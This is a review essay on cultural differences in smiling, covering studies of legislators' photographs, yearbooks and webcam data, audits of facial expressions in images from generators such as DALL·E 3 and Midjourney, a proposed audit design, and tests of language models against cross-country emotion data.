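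An earlier study by the same researchers and Rana el Kaliouby casts more doubt on using a single smile rate per country. As Girard and McDuff describe it, the study compared recordings made in market research facilities with recordings made in people's homes, with 740,984 participants in 12 countries. In the facilities, people from more individualist countries smiled more, but at home, people from more collectivist countries did. Unless the two settings attracted different kinds of people, an auditor who used only one of them could misrank the countries for the other.

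### The same occasions at different rates

People in different countries may smile at different rates but on the same occasions. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) tested this with 6 million online videos from 144 countries. One neural network identified 16 kinds of facial expression, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a sports match. In all 12 world regions compared, expressions associated with awe were more common in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph were more common in videos of sport.

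Cowen and Prasad (2021), in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, explain how the researchers ruled out a possible flaw. A network that identifies the occasion from the video might use people's faces as a clue, which would make the expressions match the occasions automatically. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 3 million other videos, identifying the occasion only from the title and description, and got similar results.

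Cowen and Keltner report that 70% of the associations between expressions and contexts were shared across regions. Scientific American overstated this in the headline of *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, which describes these expressions as the same everywhere. The 70% comes from comparing how strongly each expression is associated with each context in different regions. Suppose people smile in 80% of wedding videos and 40% of graduation videos in one region, and in 40% and 20% in another. Smiling is more associated with weddings than with graduations in both, so the regions would look similar, although people in the second smile half as often. Cowen and Keltner did find that regions differed in how often people made each expression.

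An image model could therefore draw smiles at weddings and frowns at funerals, matching what people do in most places, and still draw far too many smiles for a particular country. People also chose which videos to post, which probably favours memorable moments. According to the Enfield Independent, English-speaking people in India labelled the expressions used to train the network, so in every country it detected what they would call awe or triumph. Brooks, Kim and colleagues reduced this problem in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) by having 5,833 people in six countries imitate expressions from photographs and rate their meaning in their own languages.

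### Leaders' official photographs

Generated portraits usually show someone facing the camera, and the most similar images in these studies are photographs of politicians. In *Leaders’ Smiles Reflect Cultural Differences in Ideal Affect* (2016), Tsai, Ang and colleagues coded the official photographs of 3,372 legislators from ten countries or territories. They counted all smiles, and separately counted two kinds with raised cheeks: "excited" smiles, with the lips parted, and "calm" smiles, with the lips closed. Eight years earlier, 1,267 students in the same places had rated how often they would ideally like to feel various emotions.

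Legislators showed more excited smiles where students placed more value on excitement and similar states, with a correlation of 0.81. How often legislators smiled at all correlated at 0.93 with the Human Development Index, a measure of income, health and education, and the value placed on excitement no longer made a significant difference once the researchers controlled for development. This supports affect valuation theory more for the kind of smile than for the number of smiles. But the link between excited smiles and the value placed on excitement also became non-significant when the researchers controlled for individualism. With only ten places, these overlapping explanations are hard to separate.

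Some questionnaire results also contradicted familiar cultural contrasts. German and French students valued calm the most, and South Korean and Japanese students the least. Mexican students valued excitement no more than Chinese students did, which does not fit the description of Latin American cultures as valuing excitement highly. Each country's students came from one university, so these figures may reflect the university as much as the country.

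The researchers had first compared American and Chinese leaders in government, business and universities. Among the highest-ranked leaders, 94% of the Americans smiled, compared with 55% of the Chinese, and 40% of the Americans showed excited smiles, compared with 7% of the Chinese. Occupation made no significant difference, and neither did rank when the researchers added less prominent companies and universities.

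They also compared candidates for the US Senate with candidates for Taiwan's legislature. Excited smiles appeared in 49% of the American photographs and 8% of the Taiwanese ones, whether or not the candidate won. But the American photographs came from campaign and social media pages, while the Taiwanese ones came from the election commission's website. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the difference between campaign and official photographs, since sitting members of the US Congress showed excited smiles in only 26% of their official photographs.

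### A century of American yearbooks

American students smile more in yearbook portraits than they did in the early 1900s. For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 portraits of students from American high school yearbooks published between 1905 and 2013. Yearbook portraits can be compared across decades because their format has hardly changed. The researchers measured how far the lips curved upwards in each portrait, after checking on another set of faces that this measure rose with the strength of a smile. The average smile grew quickly from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrank somewhat in the 1960s and then grew again. Women smiled more than men throughout.

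The yearbooks do not represent all young Americans equally well. Fewer than 10% of 18-year-olds graduated from high school in the early 1900s, compared with almost 50% by the end of the 1960s, and high schools shut out most African Americans until the middle of the century. Some of the increase in smiling may come from changes in who was photographed, but that is unlikely to explain all of it, since the average face went from solemn to smiling.

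To explain the rise in smiling, Ginosar and colleagues cite the historian Christina Kotchemidova. Early sitters copied the serious faces of painted portraits, and photographers told them to say "prunes" to keep their mouths small. She argues that Kodak wanted people to associate photography with holidays and other happy occasions, and that its advertisements taught them to smile in snapshots. The yearbooks support her dates but contain no evidence about advertising. Shorter exposure times and better teeth could have produced a similar rise.

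Commercial pictures could plausibly change such a habit. Tsai and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which children who heard an exciting storybook then preferred excited states more than children who heard a calm one did. But that was an immediate effect on young children, while Kotchemidova's claim is about decades of advertising to a whole country.

The yearbooks also show that migration history cannot fully explain smiling in photographs. Americans in 1905 already had ancestors from many countries, yet they did not smile much in portraits. A long history of migration may encourage people to smile at one another, but the habit of smiling at a camera came later and spread within about 50 years. An image model trained on both old and new American photographs would have learned from two quite different customs.

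### Choosing a human baseline for generated portraits

The table below combines the figures from Tsai and colleagues, Girard and McDuff, and Krys and colleagues for the ten places in the study of legislators.

| Place | Legislators who smile | Legislators with excited smiles | Time spent smiling at an advertisement | Effect of a smile on judged intelligence (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97% | 26% | 12.5% | 0.15 |
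| Germany | 93% | 21% | n/a | 1.01 |
| France | 90% | 16% | n/a | −0.16 |
| Hong Kong | 89% | 8% | 4.1% | 0.01 |
| South Korea | 89% | 20% | 4.5% | −0.36 |
| United Kingdom | 83% | 21% | 9.3% | 0.32 |
| Taiwan | 77% | 7% | 5.7% | 0.15 |
| Japan | 76% | 12% | 2.8% | −0.41 |
| Mexico | 66% | 8% | 4.2% | −0.09 |
| China | 45% | 3% | 3.4% | 0.54 |

South Korean legislators nearly always smile in their official photographs, although South Korean students thought smiling people less intelligent. In China, fewer than half of the legislators smile, but students thought smiling people more intelligent. The students and legislators differ in age, and politicians want more from a photograph than to look intelligent. Still, anyone who used students' judgments of smiling to predict how often legislators smile, or the reverse, would make bad mistakes.

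The choice of baseline can decide the result of an audit. Suppose an image model puts smiles on 90% of its portraits for every country. Compared with the legislators, that rate is 45 percentage points too high for China and 14 too high for Japan, but 7 too low for the United States. Compared with people watching advertisements, it is 77 points too high for Americans. The second comparison is misleading because people pose for portraits, while the webcams recorded viewers' moment-by-moment reactions to commercials. Webcam recordings would be a better baseline for generated video of people watching television.

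Judgments of smiles cannot show what share of a country's portraits should have them. The d of 0.54 for China measures only how much a smile changes a rating. Judgments could help test whether an error in the level of smiling does any harm, if people in each country rated generated portraits with and without smiles. The test would need many pictures of each person, because *Understanding trait impressions from faces* (Sutherland and Young, 2022) reports that impressions can vary as much between photographs of one person as between different people.

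The legislators' photographs are a good baseline for a generated portrait of a politician, but auditors could not easily use them to identify a model's default as American, because the United States and Germany are only 4 points apart on all smiles and 5 points apart on excited ones. Excited smiles separate the United States from Hong Kong much better than the overall smile rate does, so an audit should record both. Auditors would have to use the same definition of an excited smile, because most of the American smiles lacked raised cheeks and counted as neither excited nor calm. The researchers suspect that retouching had removed some of the creases around the eyes.

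The legislators are a weaker guide for portraits of teachers or nurses. Most of the legislators are men, and women smile more, at least in some countries. In *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, women smiled in a larger share of videos than men did, by about 9 percentage points in the United States and 6 in Germany and the United Kingdom. A model that drew more women than men could therefore appear to produce too many smiles compared with a mostly male baseline. The ten places also include none in Africa, South Asia or the Middle East, so the data provide no baseline for portraits of people there.

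An auditor who needs a comparison set would have to collect photographs of Nigerian teachers, preferably recent, and match them to the generated pictures by gender, age and purpose. For studies of first impressions, Sutherland and Young recommend finding pictures through local as well as foreign search engines and asking people from the region whether they are representative. The same precautions would help here, because a search engine's most popular results may be stock photographs of models who are paid to smile.

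## Facial expressions in generated images: case reports and audits

### Selfies of samurai and conquistadors

In early 2023, a user of Midjourney, a commercial image generator, made a slideshow that appeared on Reddit. Its premise was that a time traveller had taught the warriors of the past to take selfies. The 18 pictures showed groups including samurai, Aztec warriors, Spanish conquistadors and French soldiers of the First World War, all crowding into the frame and grinning at the camera. Jenka Gurfinkel, a designer who had emigrated from the Soviet Union to the United States, wrote about them in *AI and the American Smile* (2023). To her, the pictures seemed to show modern Americans dressed up as people from other cultures. She inferred that American-influenced pictures dominate the training data and that AI was producing a "visual monoculture of facial expressions".

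Gurfinkel's main evidence about people is a dissertation by Maria Arapova, who asked 130 students what they would do after catching a stranger's eye in public. About 90% of the Americans and Europeans chose an answer that included a smile, compared with 15% of the Russians. This supports Gurfinkel's point about Russia, but because it groups Americans with Europeans, it cannot show that the smile in the pictures is specifically American. It also concerns strangers at a bus stop, whereas the warriors in the pictures are posing with friends.

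She also compared the generated pictures with old photographs, such as one of unsmiling Native American chiefs from 1865. She acknowledges that photographers with a colonial point of view shaped many such images. The date matters too, because Americans rarely smiled in portraits until well into the 20th century, as the yearbooks show. Gurfinkel asks whether US Navy officers in the Second World War would have grinned as broadly as Midjourney showed them. If not, the model's mistake was partly about period as well as nationality.

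In a short response also titled *AI and the American Smile*, Stephen Downes points out that the prompt contained the words "Everyone smiling directly at the camera". Midjourney drew smiles because the user had asked for them, so the pictures are not evidence of what it draws by default. Downes also argues that nobody can say what an Aztec selfie should look like, since there are none. He says most real selfies show broad American smiles and sees no reason to expect anything else from a model.

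The first point refutes the claim that Midjourney added unwanted smiles. But the prompt did not specify wide grins, so a model could have given some groups small, closed-mouth smiles. If all 18 groups do smile in the same way, the images could be flattening cultural differences. However, nobody measured the smiles, and whoever made the slideshow may have chosen pictures that looked good together.

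Downes's point about selfies also needs evidence, since he gives no figures and people in different countries may not smile equally in pictures they choose for themselves. *Do They All Look the Same?* (2016), a study of Twitter profile photographs, found that Japanese users smiled the most and Chinese users the least, with Koreans in between. Twitter is blocked in mainland China, so its Chinese users are hardly typical. Still, if selfies vary in a similar way, a model that gives everyone the same grin matches only some people's customs.

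The machine ethicist Oliver Bendel read Gurfinkel's essay and tried something similar with DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Robophilosophy's *American Smile* describes how he asked for smiling people from different eras and cultures, then for smiling bears and aliens. Nearly all of them smiled in much the same way. Bendel published his prompts with the pictures, which makes his series easier to check than the slideshow. But he too asked for smiles, so at most he shows that DALL·E 3 has one way of drawing them. The bears add little, because an illustrator would probably give a smiling bear a human smile too.

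Prompts that don't specify an expression are more informative. According to Örebro University's *Study of AI images*, Gustav Westberg and Gunhild Kvåle gave DALL·E 3 general instructions such as "create images of teenagers", and also had it write its own prompts. The teenagers were ethnically diverse but always looked happy. The researchers believe that OpenAI introduced the diversity after critics complained about earlier versions. If so, a developer can diversify the people in its images without diversifying their expressions. The analysis was qualitative, so it gives no smile rate to compare with photographs of real teenagers.

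### Counting smiles

In spring 2024, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala asked DALL·E 3 and Ideogram for four pictures of each of 85 occupations (*The Digital Mirror*, 2025). The prompts gave little more than the job title, such as "An image of a speech therapist". After discarding pictures without a usable face, they coded the expressions in the remaining 602. A year later, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel asked three models for a "color portrait photograph" of a man or a woman and coded 770 faces (*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, 2026).

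| Study | Model | Subject | Women smiling | Men smiling | All faces smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leppälampi and colleagues | Ideogram 1.0 | Workers | 74.5% | 33.3% | 55% |
| Leppälampi and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | Workers | 66.7% | 27.6% | 32% |
| Weinmann and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | A man or a woman | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weinmann and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | A man or a woman | n/a | n/a | 97.3% |
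| Weinmann and colleagues | Midjourney 6.1 | A man or a woman | n/a | n/a | 0.8% |

Image generators do not share one default expression. In Weinmann and colleagues' portraits, every DALL·E 3 face smiled, but only two of Midjourney's did. The team made half the pictures four weeks after the others, so a brief change in one product is unlikely to explain the difference. The result also supports Downes's case. Midjourney, which made the warrior selfies, hardly ever drew a smile when the prompt did not request one, which makes it more likely that the wording of the prompt caused those grins. This is not proof, because the portraits came from version 6.1, which is newer than the one Gurfinkel saw.

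The same model can also have different smile rates in different audits. About a third of the workers DALL·E 3 generated in one audit were smiling, compared with everyone in the portraits it generated in another. The subject matter may explain some of this difference. A worker may be busy with a patient or a machine, and Leppälampi and colleagues coded nearly half of DALL·E 3's men as "focused", while someone sitting for a portrait is simply facing the camera. The two teams also used the model through different products, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing, which may alter a user's prompt in different ways. An auditor who used only one of these set-ups could therefore have concluded that DALL·E 3 generates rather serious people, or that it always generates cheerful ones.

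The difference in smiling between Ideogram's and DALL·E 3's pictures of workers is also smaller than it looks, because both models drew women smiling more often than men and Ideogram drew more women. Women made up 153 of Ideogram's 291 workers but only 39 of DALL·E 3's 311. If each model had drawn equal numbers of women and men, and its smile rate for each sex had stayed the same, 54% of Ideogram's workers and 47% of DALL·E 3's would have smiled. The models differ more in toothy smiles, which about 42% of Ideogram's workers and 19% of DALL·E 3's would have had after the same adjustment.

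Official photographs of legislators are a poor baseline for portraits of unnamed men and women, because politicians are seeking votes. Stable Diffusion XL's smiling rate of 97.3% almost equals that of American legislators, but German legislators smile nearly as often. Midjourney's rate of 0.8% is far below that of legislators in any of the ten places in that study, so if its default has a cultural origin, these photographs don't show it.

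### Why a gender gap is not yet a cultural one

Both teams were studying gender stereotypes, and neither mentioned a nationality in its prompts. Weinmann and colleagues had planned to compare how many women and men smiled, but almost every face from two models smiled and almost none from the third did. The researchers therefore measured how far the lips curved, using the method from the yearbook study. The women's smiles were stronger, averaging 16.6 degrees compared with 14.0 for the men, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations.

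Women smile more than men in American yearbooks, and *Do They All Look the Same?* reports the same pattern in China, Japan and South Korea. If a model draws women smiling more than men, the direction of that gap therefore does not show which country's pictures it learned from.

The gap among generated workers is about 40 percentage points in both models, compared with less than 10 among the Americans, Germans and Britons filmed watching advertisements. The models may be exaggerating a real difference, but people at work and people watching advertisements are not comparable enough to confirm this.

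Part of the gap in smiling between women and men comes from occupation, because the models drew more women in caring and service roles. When Leppälampi and colleagues looked only at occupations in which most Finnish workers are women, the share of men smiling rose from 33% to 50% in Ideogram's pictures and from 28% to 40% in DALL·E 3's, while women's rates rose by only 5 to 8 percentage points. To use this as evidence about culture, researchers would need to compare the models' gap with the gap in photographs of nurses and electricians from several countries, and show that it resembled one country's gap more than the others'.

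Gender can also create an apparent cultural difference where none exists, because a small change to a prompt can change the sex ratio of the pictures. Stable Diffusion XL drew women in 87.5% of Weinmann and colleagues' pictures of "a person" but in none of the 64 pictures of "a competent person". If naming a country had a similar effect, the smile rate would probably change too, even if the model drew women from every country smiling equally often, and did the same for men.

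### The people a model draws for each emotion

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) varied the emotion in the prompt and recorded who appeared in the images. They tested four models from Western developers, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and four from Chinese developers (Hunyuan, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1). They prompted each model for a front-facing portrait of a happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful person, or of a person with no emotion specified. Each model generated 1,000 faces for each of these seven conditions, 56,000 in total. The researchers then used software to estimate each person's gender, race, age and attractiveness.

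Naming an emotion in the prompt changed the age, race and gender of the people in the pictures as well as their expressions. When the prompt asked for anger, the share of faces aged 20 to 39 fell from 80% to 40%, and the share aged 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 54%. Disgust raised the share of White faces from 49% to 81% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26% to 2%. Sadness, fear, anger and disgust all produced more men. The total variation distance, the share of faces that would have to move to another category to undo the change, averaged 0.48 for anger and 0.17 for happiness.

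Asking the models for happy faces makes little difference to the age, race and gender of the people they draw. This doesn't show that their default faces are already happy, because a model could draw the same sort of people with or without a smile. Wei and colleagues state that they studied which groups the models draw for each emotion, not whether people in different cultures would recognise the expressions. They did not report how many of the 8,000 faces generated without a requested emotion were smiling, but they have released their data, so another team could probably count.

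The Western and Chinese models drew broadly similar populations. The comparison used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For race, the divergence was 0.02 between the average Western model and the average Chinese model, 0.31 between a typical pair of Western models, and 0.46 between a typical pair of Chinese models. The first figure is lower partly because averaging four models smooths out their individual differences. The divergence between two group averages can never exceed the average divergence of the individual cross-group pairs. Comparing every Western model with every Chinese model would have been fairer.

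Hunyuan drew Asian faces about 90% of the time, but most of the other Chinese models overrepresented White people, much as the Western ones did. A model from a Chinese company therefore may not follow Chinese display rules, but drawing White faces doesn't mean it follows American ones, since it could give those faces any expression.

Wei and colleagues also tested the Chinese models with prompts in Chinese. The bias towards White faces remained, and the share of White faces rose in three of the four models. Women made up 46% of the faces Kolors generated when the prompt was in English and 0.3% when it was in Chinese, although the Chinese prompt did not specify a gender.

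A shift like this could badly mislead an audit of smiles. Suppose a model drew 74.5% of women and 33.3% of men smiling whatever the prompt language, as Ideogram did with workers. If its share of women fell as far as Kolors's did, its overall smile rate would drop from 52% to 33%. An auditor might attribute the 19-point drop to more reserved expressions in Chinese, when only the share of women had changed. Comparing smile rates across languages separately for women and men would avoid the mistake.

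### When a model ignores the requested emotion

A model's defaults can also override the prompt. *Position* (2025) tested this with models that had undergone aesthetic alignment, which is further training to produce pictures that people generally find attractive. When asked for sadness, anger or fear, these models usually drew neutral or even positive faces, which the paper calls "toxic positivity". DanceFlux, a strongly aligned model, drew happy people reliably but failed on most of the negative emotions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the comparison model without this training, followed the negative prompts much better.

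*Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) had reported nearly the opposite, that Stable Diffusion tended to produce frightening pictures whatever the prompt. The two findings are compatible because Mehta and Buntain studied the emotion that a whole picture evokes in a viewer, and a picture of someone smiling in a sinister room can still be frightening. The two studies also tested different models.

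Neither study compared cultures, but a model that cannot draw a sad face on request will not depict mourning correctly for any country, even when the user names the country. An audit should therefore include occasions that call for a solemn face, where too much cheerfulness would do the most harm.

### Audits that compare countries

Researchers have compared generated pictures of different countries on features other than facial expression. *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) compared pictures of Eastern and Western countries from Midjourney and two newer models, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Pictures of Eastern women scored 3.90 for cultural symbols, such as traditional dress, compared with 2.43 for pictures of Western women, which scored higher for modernity. The difference between East and West was large in all three models and smallest in GPT-Image-1.

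The paper bears on expressions indirectly. One of its examples contrasts Egyptian women in traditional contexts with British women in modern settings. If a model tends to draw Egyptians at ceremonies and Britons at work, their expressions may differ because of the occasion. An auditor would have to keep the setting the same before attributing any difference to an assumption about how Egyptians smile.

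*SoS* (2026) is much broader, covering 171 cultures, 14 languages and seven image models. Each prompt consists of "A photorealistic image of a" followed by a culture and a kind of person, and native speakers translated the prompts. The researchers generated one picture per prompt and model, all with the same random seed, the number that determines a picture's starting noise. They compared the pictures using embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a picture's content. This is a sensible way to survey many cultures, but a single picture of each is not enough to measure how often a model shows people smiling.

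No published audit of image models, older or current, appears to have coded facial expressions by the nationality in the prompt, the language of the prompt or the origin of the model, and then compared them with a human baseline. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham et al., 2026), a review of fairness research, mentions facial expression only briefly, as one of several features in audits done by hand. The counts show that some models generate many smiling faces by default, but not which culture's smiles these resemble, so the idea that image models draw everyone with an American smile is still a hypothesis.

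Smith and colleagues also describe two common ideas of fairness that conflict when applied to smiles. Demographic parity requires equal results for every group, while proportional representation requires the output to match real-world statistics. A model that drew 70% of people from every country smiling would satisfy parity but erase any differences between countries in how often people smile. Proportional representation is the better starting point for expressions, although reproducing national averages could still turn them into stereotypes.

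### Designing a sound audit

To separate a model's default from its treatment of other cultures, an auditor needs at least three versions of each prompt.

| Version | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | "A portrait photograph of a teacher" | The model's default |
| Culture named | "A portrait photograph of a Japanese teacher" | Whether the default persists when the prompt names a culture |
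| Local language | The unspecified prompt in Japanese | Whether the language alone changes the expression |

All three versions should leave out words about emotion, or Downes's objection will apply again. Native speakers should translate the prompts and check that they sound equally formal. A phrase that suggests a passport photograph in one language and a family snapshot in another would produce different smiles for reasons unrelated to the model. A fourth version, naming the country in the local language, would show whether naming it has any effect beyond that of the language.

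An audit's choice of countries also matters. In *Do Facial Expressions Predict Ad Sharing?* (2019), American viewers smiled in 5.6% of video frames, Germans in 4.5% and Chinese viewers in 1.5%. An audit that compared a model only with Americans and Chinese people could not distinguish an American default from a Western one. It would also need data from Germany or France, and from a country such as Brazil or Nigeria.

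An audit also needs matching photographs of real people. *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2018) offers a partial model for collecting them. The study used about 7.2 million pictures from search engines in countries where people speak English, Spanish, Mandarin, Farsi or Russian, and only residents of those countries could judge the expressions. But the search terms were words about emotion, so the collection cannot show how often an ordinary portrait includes a smile. An auditor would search for "teacher" in each language instead.

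Coders from each culture should record whether the person smiles, how widely, and whether the teeth show. They should also say whether the picture would look normal somewhere like a local school's website, because a set of pictures can have the right smile rate and still look wrong. Every group should see pictures from the same mix of countries, with real and generated pictures shuffled together. If Japanese coders saw only Japanese teachers and American coders saw only American ones, a stricter Japanese standard for what counts as a smile would look like a lower smile rate among Japanese teachers.

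The number of pictures determines how small a difference the audit can detect. Suppose that a model draws 1,000 teachers for each of two countries, and that 70% smile in one set and 60% in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the true difference probably lies between 6 and 14 points. With 100 pictures per country, the margin would be 13 points and the audit could not rule out that there was no difference at all.

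Testing for flattening takes more data because the auditor must compare the model's gap with the gap between real populations, and both are uncertain. If the human smile rates were 70% and 40%, also from 1,000 photographs per country, the real gap would be 30 points and the model's 10. The model's gap would be 20 points smaller, with a margin of error of about 6 points. These samples could easily detect a difference of that size, but not one of 5 points.

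These margins cover only chance variation between pictures made from the same prompt. Differences in wording can matter much more, as DALL·E 3's rates of 32% and 100% suggest. If smile rates varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, an average over five prompts would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, no matter how many pictures the auditor generated from each. Fifty prompts with 20 pictures each therefore give a better estimate than one prompt with 1,000. Using the same prompts for every country also helps, because much of the effect of wording then cancels out.

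Finally, the auditor should decide in advance how large an error counts as a failure. Smith and colleagues found that many audits measure the distance from an ideal without defining an acceptable distance. One possible rule is to require the model's smile rate to be within 10 points of the human rate in every country, after allowing for the margin of error. The number 10 is arbitrary, but the coders' judgments could help to set it. If people notice nothing odd about a set of portraits whose smile rate is 10 points too high, a stricter limit would serve little purpose.

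### Software that reads expressions

Few auditors can pay people to code tens of thousands of pictures, so most will use software classifiers for at least some of the work. These classifiers learn from faces that people have labelled. *Facing Asymmetry* (2024) used 200 artificial people to work out the average face that different classifiers associate with each emotion. The averages varied with the training data, including in how far an angry mouth turned down. Two auditors using different classifiers could therefore report different rates for the same pictures.

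A label such as "happiness" is also weaker evidence of what a person feels than it appears. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) compared the expressions that software detected with the tone of what people were saying. In one set of interviews, the words were positive in 31% of the cases labelled as happiness and in 30% of those labelled as contempt. Software also judged the tone of the words, so errors in that step may explain some of the mismatch. But people smile for many reasons besides pleasure, so an audit can more reliably use software to detect raised lip corners than to detect happiness.

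Errors in classifying gender can distort the measured difference in how often women and men smile. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three gender classifiers on 26,400 generated faces and found that they misclassified women more often than men, particularly women generated with negative descriptions, including "unhappy". For example, if 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men smile, and the software mistakes 10 of the unsmiling women for men, the measured smile rates become 67% for women and 27% for men, which widens the gap from 30 percentage points to 39.

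When their software found no face in an image, Wei and colleagues discarded the image and generated a replacement. Fear caused the most rejections, because several models drew people covering their faces with both hands. Discarding them was reasonable for a study of age and race, but an audit of expressions would lose some of the most expressive images, and it should at least report how many were discarded in each condition.

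Auditors also have to validate the software on generated faces. Wei and colleagues tested theirs by generating images from prompts such as "a young Asian female" and checking whether the software gave the same description. This method works less well for expressions, because a model may draw a neutral face when prompted for a sad one, and the software's correct description would then count as an error. Human coders therefore have to label the expressions in a few hundred pictures from each country.

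The most important check is whether the software makes mistakes at the same rate on faces from different countries. If it missed 5% of the smiles on faces from one country and 15% on faces from another, a true smile rate of 70% in both would appear as 66.5% and 59.5%. This false 7-point gap is larger than the 4-point margin of error for 1,000 pictures, and generating more pictures would not remove it.

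## Language models tested against human data on emotion

Several studies have compared language models with human data on emotion country by country, which no image audit has yet done for generated expressions. Typically, researchers describe a situation, ask a model how it or someone of a given nationality would feel, and compare the answers with those of people from that country.

### Emotion words in multilingual models

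In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) first asked whether multilingual models keep each language's emotional vocabulary distinct. They studied the models' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent phrases and are similar for phrases used in similar ways.

Each model has its own coordinates, so the researchers could not compare "I feel joy" in one model directly with "I feel joy" in another. Instead, they measured how far joy lay from the other emotions in each model and calculated the correlation between the two sets of distances. The correlation is high if, for example, joy is near elation and far from anger in both models. They repeated this for 271 emotions and averaged the results.

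| Language | Similarity to English, separate one-language models | Similarity to English, one multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.222 | 0.628 |
| Chinese | 0.213 | 0.437 |
| Japanese | 0.055 | 0.485 |

When each language had its own model, the arrangement of Japanese emotion words had almost nothing in common with the English one. In XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on many languages at once, the similarity between the two was 0.485. The Japanese arrangement probably moved towards the English one, because the English words kept much the same arrangement as in the English-only model (0.758), while the Japanese words were arranged quite differently from those in the Japanese-only model (0.332).

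The size of the shift is less certain. Different teams trained the single-language models on different kinds of text, so some of the original gap between English and Japanese may not be cultural. The list of emotions was also English, so it left out any Japanese emotion with no English name, and machine translation reduced its 271 words to only 210 different Chinese ones.

### Pride, shame and eight volunteers

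Psychologists have found that Americans express pride more openly than Japanese people do, and that shame is more acceptable in Japan. Havaldar and colleagues therefore expected language-model embeddings to place "I am proud" higher in pleasantness and arousal in English than in Japanese, and "I am ashamed" lower in pleasantness. The embeddings differed slightly in pleasantness, as expected, but English pride was not higher in arousal. The researchers called the result inconclusive, which is reasonable given that they compared two sentences per language.

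They also gave GPT-3 six situations, such as receiving an award in front of coworkers, and calculated how likely the model was to continue with "I feel proud" or "I feel embarrassed". Words for pride were not consistently more likely in English, nor words for shame in Japanese. However, the calculation adds up the log probabilities of the pieces into which the model divides a sentence. Sentences with more pieces usually get lower totals whatever they mean, so differences between languages partly reflect the number of pieces. Comparing pride with shame within each language first would have been safer.

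Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 19 questions, such as how one would feel if guests kept their shoes on indoors. A rating of 7 meant the reply was just what they would expect from a native speaker. The researchers either asked in English and added a sentence such as "You live in China", or translated the question and named no country. English replies got the highest ratings. For Chinese and Japanese, the volunteers gave lower ratings when the question was translated than when it was asked in English.

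The paper's main example is a question about confronting a friend in their home. Asked in English to answer as someone living in Japan, GPT-4 wrote that it would feel nervous. Asked in Japanese, it wrote that this would be fun and a good way to deepen friendships. But the Japanese question uses the word *taiketsu*, which suggests a showdown or contest. GPT-4's answer may describe two friends playing a game, in which case it was sensible.

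Havaldar and colleagues' ratings don't establish their conclusion that GPT-4, when prompted in Japanese, responds like an American who speaks fluent Japanese. The volunteers gave one score for both language and culture, so awkward phrasing could lower it. Nobody asked Americans whether the Japanese replies matched American feelings, and they may not have matched, since Americans don't usually enjoy confronting their friends either.

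### Four hundred situations in six countries

*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used many more questions and respondents. The researchers wrote 400 questions about events such as leaving no tip or wearing black to a wedding. At least five people in each of six countries then chose the emotion they would feel: joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral (no particular emotion). The most common choice became the country's answer. The researchers then put the questions to 11 models, in English and in the local language, and checked whether each model's answer matched the country's. In the results below, the prompt named the country.

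| Country | Always answering "neutral" | GPT-4, English prompt | GPT-4, local language | Best result of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.5% | 60% | n/a | 65% |
| Mexico | n/a | 64% | 65% | 65% |
| United Arab Emirates | 58% | 55% | 48% | 61% |
| Ethiopia | n/a | 54% | 29% | 54% |
| Germany | 87% | 51% | 50% | 72% |
| India | n/a | 40% | 40% | 41% |

In Germany, 87% of the answers were "neutral", so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model. The German answer was "neutral" even for being accepted to study medicine, where the other five countries chose joy. German reserve is unlikely to explain this, and some of the German respondents may have clicked through the questions without much thought. The result may therefore be weak evidence of a level error, in which models attribute feelings to Germans that Germans don't report.

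The paper prints GPT-4's answers to seven of the questions, and these show clearer signs of flattening. People's answers differed between countries on all seven, but GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries on six of them. It predicted that people in every country would feel guilty about not tipping, although the Emirati and German answers were neutral. The researchers chose these seven questions, which may not be typical of the other 393.

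Flattening could also explain some of the low scores for India, which Belay and colleagues attribute to a lack of Indian culture in the training data. Because India's answers differed most from those of the other countries, a model that gave the same answers for every country would tend to do worst on India, even if its answers were not particularly Western.

In a further test, the questions were in English and the prompts named no country, which is close to testing the models' defaults. GPT-4 agreed with the Mexican answers 63% of the time and with the American ones 58%. The other three commercial models, two versions of Claude and one of Gemini, also agreed more often with the Mexican answers, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Most of the smaller open models agreed more often with the American answers. With 400 questions, gaps of this size could be due to chance or to how often each model answers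 "neutral", but they give little support to the idea that every model's default is American.

In Belay and colleagues' tables, naming the country barely changed GPT-4's accuracy in Hindi (41% without it, 40% with it), although their text reports a 21-point gain. The language of the prompt sometimes mattered much more. GPT-4's accuracy for Ethiopia fell from 54% in English to 29% in Amharic. The questions and the culture were the same, so the drop was probably due to GPT-4's weaker Amharic.

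### The emotions that Americans and Latin Americans express

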